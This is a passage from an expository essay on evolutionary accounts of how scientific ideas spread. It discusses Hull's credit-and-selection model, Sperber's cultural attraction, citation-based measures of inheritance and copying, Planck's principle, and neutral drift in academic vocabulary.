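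People who rebuild an idea for themselves tend to converge on similar versions, even if none of them copies faithfully. Sperber and his collaborators call this cultural attraction, and they call the version on which people converge an attractor. Some attractors may come from mental abilities that all humans share. *The Trouble with Memes* argues that the information these abilities handle best is what children learn most readily and what is most likely to recur in different cultures. Shared abilities explain folk tales better than they explain science, since much of science conflicts with intuition, such as the fact that the Earth is moving. Heintz therefore adds shared training as a source of attractors, because it gives the members of a field a common framework for interpreting what they read.

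Heintz concludes that Campbell's "selective retention" misdescribes how theories spread. Scientists rarely try to reproduce an idea exactly, because they want to apply it to their own problems, so they alter it at almost every step. Heintz thinks these alterations come too fast to leave a stable population of ideas for selection to act on. Saying that scientists "retain" a theory also assumes the stability that needs explaining.

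The example of the proof supports the first half of this argument better than the second. It shows that learners rebuild what they learn, but a geologist could reconstruct Wegener's reasoning perfectly and still reject his theory. Attraction can explain why everyone's version of continental drift looked much the same without explaining why the theory had few adherents in 1940 and many in 1970.

Rebuilding a theory can also make it more or less accurate. A mathematician can use her training to correct a misprinted proof, but a geologist who has learned that continents are fixed may distort a report of matching fossils by adding a land bridge.

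### Many teachers

Another objection is that ideas often have no single line of descent, a point made by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the mathematical theory of cultural evolution. Each copy of a gene comes from one parent, so biologists can in principle trace it back through a single line. But few geologists in 1970 could have named one person from whom they had learned plate tectonics, because they had picked it up from lectures, journals and colleagues.

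Because people get ideas from many sources, it is also harder to tell why an idea spread. When a genetic variant spreads quickly, biologists usually infer that it helps its carriers reproduce. But a dull tune can become famous because a record company pays to have it played on every radio station, and a theory can spread because a ministry requires every school to use a textbook that teaches it.

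The arithmetic of selection still works despite this objection, because it uses only the rates at which theories gain adherents and does not require a family tree. Being the only theory in the textbooks raises a theory's fitness, just as good evidence does.

### Selection without faithful copying

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) used mathematical models to answer critics of the view that ideas spread by copying. The critics argued that ideas have no sharp boundaries, that people transmit them inaccurately, and that learners reconstruct them in ways biased toward certain forms, called attractors. They concluded from these premises that replicator models are inappropriate, and that selective learning can neither keep a tradition stable nor improve it step by step. Henrich and Boyd argued that none of these conclusions follows, even if the premises are true.

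A tradition can be stable even when individuals learn badly. In an invented example, everyone in a field holds version A of a theory, but a newcomer who studies a colleague's account mistakes A for B, or B for A, a fifth of the time. If each newcomer learns from one person, A's share falls to 80% in the first generation and 68% in the second, and keeps falling towards half. If each newcomer instead reads five accounts and adopts whichever version most of them seem to contain, descent no longer forms a simple family tree, but 94% of the first generation get A, and its share then levels off at about 85%.

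Selection can also operate when there are attractors. If several attractors are strong, people's versions form separate clusters around them, and these clusters behave much like the discrete variants of the simpler models. A weak preference among learners can then determine which cluster grows. The view that continents are fixed and the view that they move could have been two such clusters, each containing many slightly different versions.

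Selection and attraction can also favour different versions of a theory. Suppose version A attracts 1.2 learners for every one that B attracts, but some people who study A rebuild it as B, which is more intuitive. If 1% of A's learners do this, A still ends up with 94% of the field. At 10% it ends up with 40%, and above one in six it disappears. Whether ideas change too fast for selection, as Heintz claims, therefore depends on how the rate of change compares with the strength of selection, and the answer may differ between a mathematical proof and a loose theory of society.

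Selection can work even on ideas that blend. If every student adopts the average of two unrelated teachers' opinions, half the variation in the field disappears in each generation, leaving less for selection to act on. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that selection can still produce adaptation under blending inheritance if new variation arises fast enough, though it would have to arise far faster than genetic mutation does. Scientists revise their ideas much more often than genes mutate, so theories may meet this condition.

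### When two versions are the same theory

If scientists alter a theory whenever they pass it on, it may eventually become a different theory. Hull's test of descent would still count it as the same theory, even if it came to contradict the original. Hull accepted this consequence, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought it refuted the test. Abrantes and El-Hani quote Gould's example of an unbroken chain of teachers and students that leads from Darwin to people who believe that each species was separately created within six days, and whose creationism would therefore count as Darwinism under Hull's test.

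Gould agreed that a theory is a historical lineage but held that its versions must also share a core of content. For Darwinism, this core consisted of claims about the level at which natural selection acts, its power to create new adaptations as well as remove the unfit, and the range of evolutionary change it can explain. Hull had already rejected the philosopher Imre Lakatos's similar idea that each research programme has a fixed "hard core", arguing that philosophers identify such cores only in retrospect. In Hull's view, every successful research programme keeps changing, and only those that failed at the start or became ideologies have a fixed set of tenets.

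Hull still needed a way to name a theory that has no fixed content, and he borrowed one from taxonomy. A biologist who discovers a species attaches its name to one specimen. The specimen need not be typical, because other organisms belong to the species if they are related to it, whether or not they resemble it. Hull suggested that one of Thomas Kuhn's exemplars could serve as the specimen for a theory. For example, the name "sea-floor spreading" could be attached to Vine and Matthews's explanation of the magnetic stripes. It would then apply to every idea descended from that explanation, however much geologists later changed it.

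The method works best when descent forms a tree. A geologist who learned both from supporters of fixed continents and from supporters of moving ones has intellectual ancestors in both camps, so descent alone does not determine which theory the geologist holds.

Hull allowed that grouping ideas by content has its uses, and studying how selection relates to truth is one of them. A lineage that includes both a claim and its denial is neither true nor false as a whole, so it makes no sense to ask whether its success is a sign of truth. Grouping ideas by descent helps explain how a particular version became common. If a hundred geologists believe that continents move, it matters whether they all learned the idea from one influential teacher or reached it separately from different evidence.

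### Measuring inheritance through citations

Citations are a partial record of descent, since they show which earlier works an author acknowledges. In *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*, Tobias Kuhn, Matjaž Perc and Dirk Helbing (2014) used them to look for phrases that papers inherit from the papers they cite. Their data included 47.1 million publication records, but they concentrated on the titles and abstracts of almost half a million physics papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1893 and 2009.

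The meme score of a word or phrase is its frequency multiplied by its propagation score. Frequency is the share of all papers that contain the phrase. The propagation score is "sticking" divided by "sparking". Sticking is the share of papers that contain the phrase among those that cite at least one paper containing it, and sparking is the same share among papers that cite none. A high propagation score means that authors seldom use the phrase unless they cite someone who used it before.

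The figures below are invented, for a field of 10,000 papers.

| Phrase | Frequency | Sticking | Sparking | Propagation score | Meme score | Meme score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technical term in 200 papers | 0.02 | 150 / 400 = 0.375 | 50 / 9,600 = 0.0052 | 72 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| "Method", in 3,000 papers | 0.30 | 2,500 / 8,000 = 0.31 | 500 / 2,000 = 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
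| An odd phrase in 2 papers, one citing the other | 0.0002 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 / 9,999 = 0.0001 | 9,999 | 2.00 | 0.13 |

"Method" is fifteen times as common as the technical term but scores lower, because authors use it almost as often when the papers they cite do not use it. Some rare phrases would get the highest scores by chance, so Kuhn and colleagues add a few fictitious papers to the counts. Normally, three contain every phrase and cite nothing, and three contain no phrases and cite everything. This hardly affects the scores of common phrases but sharply lowers those of rare ones.

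To check the results, the researchers had two doctoral students in physics judge the 150 highest-scoring phrases, mixed with 300 chosen at random. The students agreed that 81% of the high-scoring phrases were important physics concepts, compared with 25% and 19% in the two random sets. About 70% of the ten highest-scoring phrases also appeared in a list of physics terms from Wikipedia, but only 26% of the top hundred did. When the researchers shuffled the texts among papers of similar date while keeping the pattern of citations, the number of phrases with a score above zero fell from about 1.4 million to 89,356.

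These checks show that the score finds real topics in physics, but not that authors got the phrases from the papers they cite. A physicist who already works on graphene will both use the word and cite other papers that use it. Shuffling the texts breaks up this grouping by topic along with any inheritance, so it cannot separate the two. Sperber's objection applies here too, since similarity and a link between two papers do not prove that one copied the other.

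The score also does not measure whether authors accept the theory that a phrase names. "Unparticle", which names a hypothetical kind of matter that no experiment has detected, came second in the physics list. "Higgsless", which describes theories without the Higgs boson, came fiftieth, and in 2012 physicists announced the discovery of a Higgs boson. A paper against Higgsless theories raises the score of "Higgsless" as much as a paper in favor of them. Scores can also fall without a theory being rejected. "Fission" dominated in the 1960s and 1970s and then declined, though physicists still believed that nuclei split.

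Ideas can also spread without citations. The information scientist Katherine McCain studied papers on evolutionarily stable strategies, patterns of behaviour that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted them. By about 2000, at least 40% of these papers cited none of the works that had introduced the concept. Biologists had come to treat the concept as common knowledge.

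### A copied mistake

A mistake can be better evidence of copying than a correct idea, because two people are less likely to make the same mistake independently. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) drew general principles of social evolution from a model in the first part of the paper. The model explains why animals help their relatives by showing that a gene for helping can spread because relatives often carry copies of it. Dawkins later used the paper to illustrate the spread of a meme. Its citations grew by almost 30% a year until the mid-1980s and then by about 6% a year, close to the growth rate of the scientific literature as a whole.

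During the 1970s, many authors cited Hamilton's "The genetical evolution of social behaviour" under the wrong title, as "The genetical theory of social behaviour". The biologists Jon Seger and Paul Harvey realised that the error could be used to trace influence, and followed it back to Edward O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975). Hamilton's title page has the correct title, and nobody could work out the wrong one from the theory, so most of those who printed it had presumably copied it from another reference list.

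Even this error had more than one origin. It also appears in *The Selfish Gene*, and Dawkins at first suspected that it had come from Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975), but he then found it in a reading list given to Oxford students in 1970. He explained in his second edition (1989) that evolutionary biologists know Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* so well that they think of "theory" as soon as they read "the genetical". Shared training had led two people to the same mistake, as Sperber's account would predict, and other authors then copied it.

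Someone could copy the wrong title of Hamilton's paper without having an opinion about his theory. They might have accepted it, rejected it or never opened the paper, and all three cases would add equally to the paper's citation count.

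## Competition for credit among scientists

Scientists care a great deal about citation counts, even though the counts are a poor guide to what they believe, and Hull thought this concern helps to explain why science works. His explanation rests on what Vecchi, in *Epistemological Prospects of Evolutionary Models of the Growth of Knowledge*, summarises as curiosity, credit and checking. Scientists want to find out about the world, want recognition for what they find, and can check one another's claims. Hull assumes all three and asks how people in that position would behave.

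### Trading credit for support

Hull uses "credit" mainly to mean that other scientists use a person's work and say whose it is. Hull writes that the worst thing one scientist can do to another is to ignore their work, and the best is to build on it with an explicit acknowledgement. Using it without acknowledgement falls in between.

Scientists want full credit for their ideas and full support for them, but Hull argues that they have to give up some of one to get the other. A new claim is easier to accept if it rests on work that readers already trust. A geophysicist who explained the magnetic stripes on the sea floor could make the explanation more credible by citing Hess's idea that the floor spreads, but readers would then see that part of the explanation was Hess's.

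In Hull's account, scientists give credit in exchange for support, and how much they gain depends on whom they cite. Citing a famous scientist adds valuable support, and omitting the name gains nothing because the relevant readers already know whose idea it was. Citing a graduate student adds little support, so a supervisor loses little by leaving the student's name out. Hull's mechanism therefore predicts that scientists will share credit when doing so benefits them, not that they will share it fairly.

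The desire for credit also makes scientists publish. A scientist with a new result could gain by keeping it secret and working out the consequences alone, but by convention the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Hull supports this with the example of the French Academy, founded in 1666, which at first credited papers to the society as a whole. According to Vecchi, members complained about the lack of reward and became more secretive. In 1699 the Academy revised its constitution so that each member would enrich it with "his discoveries and improve himself at the same time". Hull says that other attempts to organise science around anonymous cooperation also failed, but he admits that people have tried only a few alternatives and that dozens of others might work.

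### Students, allies and research groups

Graduate students can offer a scientist little in the short term, but they are likely to be the main route by which the scientist's ideas reach the next generation. Hull therefore borrows Hamilton's concept of inclusive fitness, which counts copies of an organism's genes in its relatives as well as in its own offspring. A scientist's conceptual inclusive fitness likewise depends on how far others, including students and allies, take up the scientist's ideas.

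An invented example shows how this could make generosity worthwhile. Suppose that a supervisor spends time helping a student, and as a result other scientists use her own papers four fewer times and the student's papers ten more times. If half of those ten uses pass on the supervisor's ideas, she gains five uses and loses four. If only a third do, she gains about three and would have done better to work alone. The student may see the exchange differently, and Hull expects supervisors and students to come into conflict much as parents and offspring do. He does not suppose that anyone makes this calculation. He thinks most scientists are hardly more reflective than flour beetles, which behave in ways that raise their inclusive fitness without knowing that it exists.

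A scientist's conceptual inclusive fitness is different from the fitness of a theory. If a rival publishes a scientist's idea as his own, the idea may spread just as fast, but its originator loses, because scientists want others to accept their views and credit them.

Scientists also form groups, because few have all the skills their problems require. One may be good at mathematics and another at collecting clean data. Hull calls these groups "demes", the biologist's word for small local populations whose members breed mainly with one another. Most groups dissolve before anyone outside notices them. When one occasionally seems to have achieved something, outsiders either refute its ideas or adopt them. Some biologists think new species form fastest when a population is divided into small, partly isolated demes, and Hull expects ideas to change fastest when scientists are divided into competing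 groups.

Lakatos argued that priority disputes make sense between rival research programmes but come only from vanity within a single programme. Hull had no systematic data, but his impression was that such disputes are just as common within programmes. His account predicts this, since loyalty to a group has limits, and a scientist who feels that the group is taking too much of the credit has a reason to fight for more.

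### Who does the testing

Hull thinks that scientists would never get anything done if they had to check every result before using it. They tend to test findings that threaten their own work and to adopt those that support it without testing them. A scientist's allies are therefore the people most exposed to that scientist's mistakes. Hull advises anyone who begins to doubt a colleague's reliability to end the collaboration, since rechecking the colleague's work would defeat the purpose of working together.

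The most severe tests of a paper come from rival scientists. Colleagues in the same research group criticise it before publication, but unlike rivals they share many of its assumptions and have a stake in its success.

The argument depends on opponents who are able and willing to test the claim. If an error suits everyone, no one has a motive to expose it. Few American geologists in the 1930s stood to gain by refuting the hypothesis of sunken land bridges, which let them keep believing that the continents were fixed. On Hull's account, geologists who favoured moving continents had a motive to attack the hypothesis, but there were not many of them in America.

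### Why error costs more than theft

Hull distinguishes two ways scientists break their own rules. "Stealing" is taking credit for someone else's work. "Lying" is publishing something the author knows to be false or has not done the work to support, so it includes careless research as well as invented data. Scientists punish lying much more severely, and Hull believes it is also much rarer.

Hull explains the difference by who is harmed. A stolen result is as useful as a properly credited one, so a single theft harms only the person who deserved the credit, whereas a false result harms everyone who relies on it. His example is the British psychologist Cyril Burt. Colleagues were not especially troubled when they thought Burt had merely taken credit for his assistants' work. They became alarmed when it began to appear that he had invented both the assistants and their data, because they had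 based their own published work on his results.

Self-interest can explain conduct usually attributed to scientists' honesty. Scientists who publish carelessly risk losing the credit they hoped to gain by publishing, and colleagues who expose the error are protecting their own papers. Hull thinks self-interest coincides with the interests of others more often in science than in hospitals and universities, where people often have to choose between their own interests and those of patients or students.

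As evidence that scientists mostly behave well, Hull cites William Raub, an official of the US National Institutes of Health, who reported in 1985 that the agency had detected fifty cases of serious fraud among 20,000 projects in five years, or one project in 400. Most of the cases involved things like sloppy record-keeping. But the figure covers only detected fraud, and Hull's explanation applies only to errors that others can trace. If a false result doesn't affect anyone else's experiments, or if others blame their own technique when they can't reproduce it, the scientist who published it may suffer no consequences. Hull called biomedical research "the best example of science at its worst", because competition there had become so fierce, and the field so crowded, that the usual controls might be breaking down.

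### A war among systematists

Hull, in *Science as a Process* (1988), tried out the mechanism on systematics, the branch of biology that classifies organisms. Three schools competed in the field. Evolutionary taxonomists, who weighed both descent and similarity, dominated in the 1950s. Pheneticists, who grouped organisms by overall similarity across many traits, rose quickly and then almost disappeared. Cladists, who grouped them strictly by the order in which lineages branched, were dominant by the 1980s. Hull went to the systematists' meetings, refereed papers and interviewed the participants. He also compiled records of who edited the main journal, *Systematic Zoology*, and which of its papers were cited most.

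According to Vecchi, Hull attributes the cladists' victory largely to their cohesion. James Farris, Gareth Nelson and Norman Platnick promoted their views aggressively, claimed Karl Popper as their philosophical authority, and understood the value of controlling journals and societies. Cladists defended one another in public and kept dissenters out of important positions. Yet they agreed with one another no more than their rivals did, and Farris stayed allied with Nelson and Platnick despite substantial theoretical differences. The cladists later split into two schools, as a small, fast-changing population might.

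The journal's refereeing records show more directly how far factions influence publication. *Systematic Zoology* let Hull examine its editorial records for a 1983 study covering 31 years. Many systematists believed that the journal had favoured certain approaches in certain periods, but *Social Construction in Two Biologists' Articles*, a study of how journals review papers, reports that Hull found no evidence of this. Vecchi, however, reports from the later book that factionalism in refereeing increased while cladists controlled the journal, though not to an extreme degree.

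These two findings are compatible, because referees can be partisan without giving either side an advantage. Suppose that cladist referees recommend 80% of cladist papers and 60% of phenetic ones, and that phenetic referees do the reverse. If the editor sends each school's papers to equal numbers of referees from both camps, 70% of each school's papers get a favourable report. Hull's mechanism needs this kind of balance, which would be lost if one camp supplied most of the referees, so control of the editorship matters more than the bias of any one referee.

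Farris, one of the victorious cladists, rejects the whole history in *Processed science* (2018), calling Hull's book "heavily fictionalized" and accusing Hull of routinely suppressing or altering information unfavourable to the pheneticists. Farris is hardly a neutral witness, but the charge matters because the case for cohesion depends on Hull's descriptions of the people involved. Even if those descriptions are correct, one victory cannot show that cohesion caused it. Cladists may have won because biologists found their methods more useful, and historians may have overlooked other close-knit groups that failed. Vecchi accepts that groups can succeed because of their properties as groups, but thinks this only adds to the other explanations of such episodes.

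### Persuasion or funerals

Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, and that persuasion plays little part. Whether he was right is especially important for Hull, whose definition of selection depends on the success or extinction of interactors. If scientists are the interactors, this definition describes one generation replacing another better than it describes a scientist who changes their mind after reading a convincing paper.

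Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond had already tested Planck's claim in 1978 by comparing the ages of British scientists who accepted evolution between 1859 and 1869 with the ages of those who did not. Those who rejected it were about ten years older on average. Yet *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) lists the study among those that gave Planck's claim little support. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, describes what appears to be the same study, of 78 scientists, as showing that age had no influence.

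Age probably has some influence on whether scientists accept a theory, but it can be a minor factor even when opponents are on average ten years older than supporters. Suppose that 75 of 100 scientists accept a theory and average 40 years old, while the other 25 reject it and average 50. If ages within each group have a standard deviation of 12 years, there will be many old supporters and many young opponents, and age will account for only about 12% of the variation in who accepts the theory.

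The geologists fit Planck's claim even less well. American opinion on continental drift shifted within about a year of the 1966 results. If a career lasts forty years, death and retirement remove only about 2.5% of a field annually, so most of the change must have come from people changing their minds. Hektoen International also cites a study which found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. This may be because established scientists have less to lose by backing a controversial theory.

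Age may matter more when scientists choose what to work on. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* compares biomedical papers published since 1946 by the newness of the ideas in their texts. Younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas, and papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so. This fits Hull's picture of students and supervisors who need each other, although a researcher can try out an idea without believing it.

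### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues asked what happens to a research field when one of its leaders dies. They identified 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession in the United States, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. For each paper on which the scientist had been last author in the preceding five years, normally as head of the laboratory, a computer program found other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each set of papers counted as a subfield. The researchers then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leader with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

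A subfield may grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a death, so the researchers compared the change in activity in the affected subfields with the change in the matched ones.

| Papers published in the subfield | Change after the death, relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By the dead scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the 1% most cited of their year | +38% |
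| By everyone else, in the least cited quarter | −3% (too small to distinguish from zero) |

After five years, the newcomers' papers had made up for those the dead scientist's former co-authors no longer wrote. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the scientist's competitors to take over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics, but drew on more recent work and seldom cited papers from within the subfield.

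This supports only part of what Planck said. A leading scientist's death seems to change who works on a problem and which ideas they bring. But Azoulay and colleagues did not measure whether anyone accepted or rejected a theory, and their evidence suggests that the newcomers' work mostly did not overturn what researchers in the field already believed. They also point out that they studied ordinary research within a settled framework, whereas Planck was probably thinking of revolutions.

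The findings raise a difficulty for Hull's claim about testing, which relies on rivals to attack a group's ideas, because many potential critics seem to have stayed away until the leader died. Direct obstruction can't explain much of this. In their last five years, only three of the 452 scientists served on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. Papers by newcomers rose by 13% after the death of a scientist with more citations than the median, but by only about 4% after the death of one with fewer.

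The effect of close-knit groups was less certain. Among subfields that had lost one of the more eminent scientists, newcomers' papers rose by 14% where researchers collaborated loosely and by 7% where they formed tight cliques. The difference was not statistically significant, but its direction fits Hull's account of the cladists. If the difference is real, the cohesion that helps a group spread its ideas also protects those ideas from outsiders.

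### Whether evolution adds anything

Much of Hull's mechanism can be described without evolutionary terms. Scientists want credit, need one another's work, and have reasons to expose rivals' mistakes. Griffiths (2000), in *David Hull's Natural Philosophy of Science*, observes that Hull can be read as offering either a literal evolutionary theory of science or a sociology of science inspired by evolution. On the second reading, the mechanism resembles a market in which credit takes the place of profit. If scientists' choices explain why one theory spread, calling those choices "selection" may add nothing to the explanation.

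*Selection versus construction in science studies*, a commentary on the Intersecting Processes site, traces the problem to biology. To show that natural selection produced a trait, a biologist has to show how the trait arose and was inherited, and that its effects made it spread. But the commentary argues that many selectionist explanations do little more than repeat that one variant became more common than another. An account that reported that cladism had gained adherents and inferred that it must have been fitter would have the same flaw.

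Hull's definition rules out that empty version because it requires that scientists' interactions with the world and with one another cause the change. He also denies that deliberate choice is a reason to stop calling the process selection. Pigeon breeders choose which birds to breed, and Darwin based much of his argument for natural selection on what breeders had achieved. If intention made artificial and natural selection incomparable, Hull says, the main argument of the *Origin* would be a gigantic blunder.

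This reply shows that the evolutionary description is legitimate, but not that it adds anything to the sociology. The best candidate for such an addition is Hull's prediction that ideas change fastest in fields divided into small competing groups, because it came from biology and could turn out to be false. Testing it would require comparing many fields, and the history of systematics covers only one. Vecchi defends an evolutionary approach to science but concludes that Hull's new categories of replicator and interactor make no difference to the theory of knowledge.

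It is also unclear whether the interactor is the individual scientist or the group. Hull names individual scientists in his 1988 paper, but he also treats the cladists as a group interactor because their cohesion helped every member's ideas to spread. Biologists face a similar question when they ask whether selection acts on organisms or on groups of them, and Hull allows it to act at several levels. But the choice affects whether we explain the spread of cladism partly by Farris's skill as a campaigner, which is a trait of an individual, or by the fact that cladists stuck together better than pheneticists did.

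Scientists who change their minds do not fit either version well. When a geologist gave up the theory of fixed continents in 1967, both the geologist and the geologist's department survived. Hull could say that an interactor "proliferates" when it gains students, allies and users, and becomes extinct when others stop using its work. His definition would then cover persuasion, but "extinction" would mean something very different from what happens to organisms.

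### Whether credit is enough

Philip Kitcher and John Maynard Smith objected that the mechanism also operates outside science. Academic philosophers cite one another, compete for recognition and form schools, yet philosophy has not had the success of physics. Vecchi quotes Hull's answer that biblical scholars also cite one another, and that only the combination of curiosity, credit and checking is unique to science. The answer is reasonable, but it makes checking the main difference between science and philosophy. Where observation can seldom settle a dispute, competition for credit might reward whoever argues best.

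According to Griffiths, the philosopher Kim Sterelny questioned whether scientists who cared only about their careers would still produce reliable knowledge. They might instead behave like drug companies in an unregulated market, which can profit from medicines that don't work. Hull can reply that he assumed curiosity from the start, but then the reliability of science depends partly on a motive that his mechanism does not supply.

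Todd Grantham questioned whether a selection model can explain progress. Species adapt to local surroundings that keep changing, and most biologists deny that evolution has an overall direction. Hull answers that science differs because the laws of nature do not change while scientists look for them, so successive theories can come closer to them.

Grantham's objection is harder to meet if the standards for a good theory also change. Griffiths cites the astronomer John Herschel, who had called on scientists to explain the origin of species. Darwin's answer, a history that depended on statistical tendencies, was not the kind Herschel wanted, and it changed what biologists counted as an adequate explanation. Griffiths suggests that Hull could avoid the problem by claiming only that science is unusually good at meeting whatever goals scientists have at the time. This claim is weaker than Hull's,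 because a community can get better at meeting its standards without those standards becoming better guides to the world.

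## Ideas that spread without being better

Calling cladism fitter because it gained adherents does not explain why it gained them, and calling plate tectonics the fittest theory because it spread has the same problem. Geologists could have said the same of the theory of sunken land bridges if it had spread instead. The writer Martin Gardner made a similar complaint about memes, which he considered a clumsy vocabulary for things everybody already knows.

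Biologists face this charge too, and they answer it by measuring a cause separately from its effect. They can time how fast each wolf runs before anyone knows how many cubs it will leave. If the faster wolves then leave more cubs, which they might not have done, speed explains part of their success. To explain why a theory spread, researchers similarly have to measure a property such as how many correct predictions the theory makes, how easy it is to apply or how famous its authors are, without looking at how far it spread.

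Researchers also have to rule out luck. Suppose twenty equally good theories compete and each student adopts the view of a randomly chosen teacher. Some theories will die out and others will become common through chance alone, a process called drift. A historian will still easily find merits in the most common one. To show that selection took place, researchers need to know what drift alone would have produced.

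### What random copying looks like

Population geneticists describe drift with the neutral model. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* (Bentley, 2008) applies this model to the keywords of academic papers. In the model, authors use *N* keywords each year. A fraction μ of these are new, and each of the rest is a copy of a keyword picked at random from the year before. Authors copy one another without regard to merit, so a word's chance of being copied depends only on how common it already is.

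Random copying produces very unequal popularity. A word that appeared once in a year has more than a one-in-three chance of disappearing the next, while a word that appeared ten times is almost certain to survive. Most new words therefore vanish quickly, but the few that get through the early years by luck can become common. The resulting distribution has a long tail, with a handful of words accounting for a large share of all uses.

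The neutral model also implies a particular amount of fluctuation. If a word has a share ν of all uses, the variance *V* of its share from chance alone is

V = ν(1 − ν) / N

With 1,000 keywords a year, a word's 4% share would typically change by about 0.6 percentage points in a year. For uncommon words, 1 − ν is close to 1, so *NV*/ν should be too. New words should also keep entering the list of most popular words at a steady rate, which depends much more on μ than on *N*.

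Bentley tested these predictions on four fields, defining each as all the papers that cite one influential work. Two were from social science: a 1977 book by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and a 1998 review of the concept of social capital. The other two were from physics: a 1981 paper on how particles clump together and a 1999 paper on networks in which a few nodes have very many links. The keywords included words from the papers' titles as well as keywords their authors had listed.

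| Field, by founding work | New keywords each year, 2002–2006 | Average *NV*/ν for five top words | Turnover among the top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social theory (1977) | 21% | 1.25 | Continued |
| Social capital (1998) | 28% | 2.26 | Continued |
| Particle clumping (1981) | 16% | 1.36 | Almost stopped |
| Networks (1999) | 23% | 2.33 | Almost stopped |

Bentley concluded that vocabulary drifts in the social sciences and undergoes selection in the physical sciences. Turnover is the main evidence for this. The fluctuation ratio separates younger fields from older ones rather than physics from social science, and each word's ratio is calculated from only five yearly values. One word in the network papers, "complex", did stand out with a ratio of 5.85, after doubling in frequency between 2002 and 2006. The long-tailed distributions found in all four fields prove little because many other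 processes also produce them.

Even the difference in turnover can be explained without appealing to the merit of the words. Bentley points out that many physics journals make authors choose keywords from a fixed list, which would freeze the vocabulary. In the network papers, "network" steadily gained ground while "networks" lost it, a change that can't plausibly be credited to better science. The apparent drift in social science is also open to question. If thousands of authors choose words for good but unrelated reasons, their choices could add up to a pattern that looks like random copying. Earlier simulations of the neutral model also assumed that less than 5% of variants were new in each generation, whereas the real figures were between 16% and 28%.

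### Copied references

Misprints, like the wrong title of Hamilton's paper, give more direct evidence of copying. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) looked for wrong volume numbers, page numbers and years in references to twelve famous physics papers. One of these, by Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless, had received 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of them contained a misprint. But there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

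If each misprint had one originator, the other 151 authors must have copied theirs. At most 45 of the 196, or 23%, could have taken the details from the original paper. Correcting for new errors made while copying lowers this to 22%. The corrected estimates for the twelve papers range from 11% to 58%. Simkin and Roychowdhury combined all twelve in a simulation, got a best estimate of 18%, and concluded that authors copy between 70% and 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

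Critics suggested other reasons for repeated misprints, and Simkin and Roychowdhury checked several of them:

- Some authors repeat their own mistakes. Allowing for this raises the upper limit for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%.
- Some misprints are easier to make than others. But even if one author in fifty who made a mistake made this particular one, it would have appeared about four times, not 78.
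- The citation database adds errors of its own. Of 88 misprinted references that they looked up in the citing articles, 16 turned out to be correct there.

A harder objection is that copying a reference doesn't prove that the citing author never read the paper. In their first report, *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of citers read the original. They later admitted that this cannot be rigorously proved, but called it the simplest assumption. It isn't obviously the simplest, because a physicist who has read a paper carefully may still copy its volume and page numbers from someone else's list to save time.

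Copied mistakes about content are better evidence that people have not read a source. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study of seven papers that quoted a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and also cited an earlier article that had misquoted it in three places. Six of the seven papers repeated all three errors.

Liu, Xu and Huang (2026) looked for copied content on a larger scale in *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*. They searched cancer research for authors who seemed to have learned about a paper from an intermediate source that they did not cite. They compared over two million pairs of citation records and flagged 0.3% of them. Their method requires similar wording and at least ten shared references, so it would miss an author who copied a single reference. The low figure is therefore compatible with the estimate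 of 70% to 90%. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of frequently cited biomedical papers in which about a fifth of the inaccurate citations were linked to earlier inaccurate ones.

### Fame without merit

Simkin and Roychowdhury went on to ask whether copying could make papers famous. Their data covered about 18,500 papers published in the journal *Physical Review D* between 1975 and 1994. The papers averaged about 18 citations each, but 44 had received 500 or more. If every citation had gone to a paper picked at random, a given paper's chance of reaching 500 would have been about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

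In their model of random citing, an author picks a few papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a fixed probability. The model fits the data well with five papers and a probability of 0.14, which means that authors copy about 70% of all references. With these values, 44 of the 18,500 papers (one in 420) reach 500 citations, although no paper in the model is better than any other. Both values were chosen to fit these data, so the agreement shows only that luck and copying could have produced the famous papers.

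The simple model wrongly predicts that the oldest papers will be the most cited, whereas real papers receive fewer citations as they age. Simkin and Roychowdhury changed the model so that authors pick only recent papers and copy references from them. This fixed the ageing problem, but hardly any paper in the new model received more than a few hundred citations, while some real papers receive thousands. Allowing for the growth of the literature was not enough to close this gap.

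To make the model produce very famous papers again, Simkin and Roychowdhury gave each paper a "Darwinian fitness", the probability that an author who considers the paper will cite it. With fitness spread evenly between 0 and 1, some papers again received thousands of citations. The more realistic version therefore needs some papers to be more citable than others, which weakens the case that fame is pure luck. But Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed these differences rather than measured them. A paper's citability might come from its quality, its title or its authors' reputation, and until someone measures one of these separately, the charge of triviality applies to the model too.

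### The case of beta amyloid

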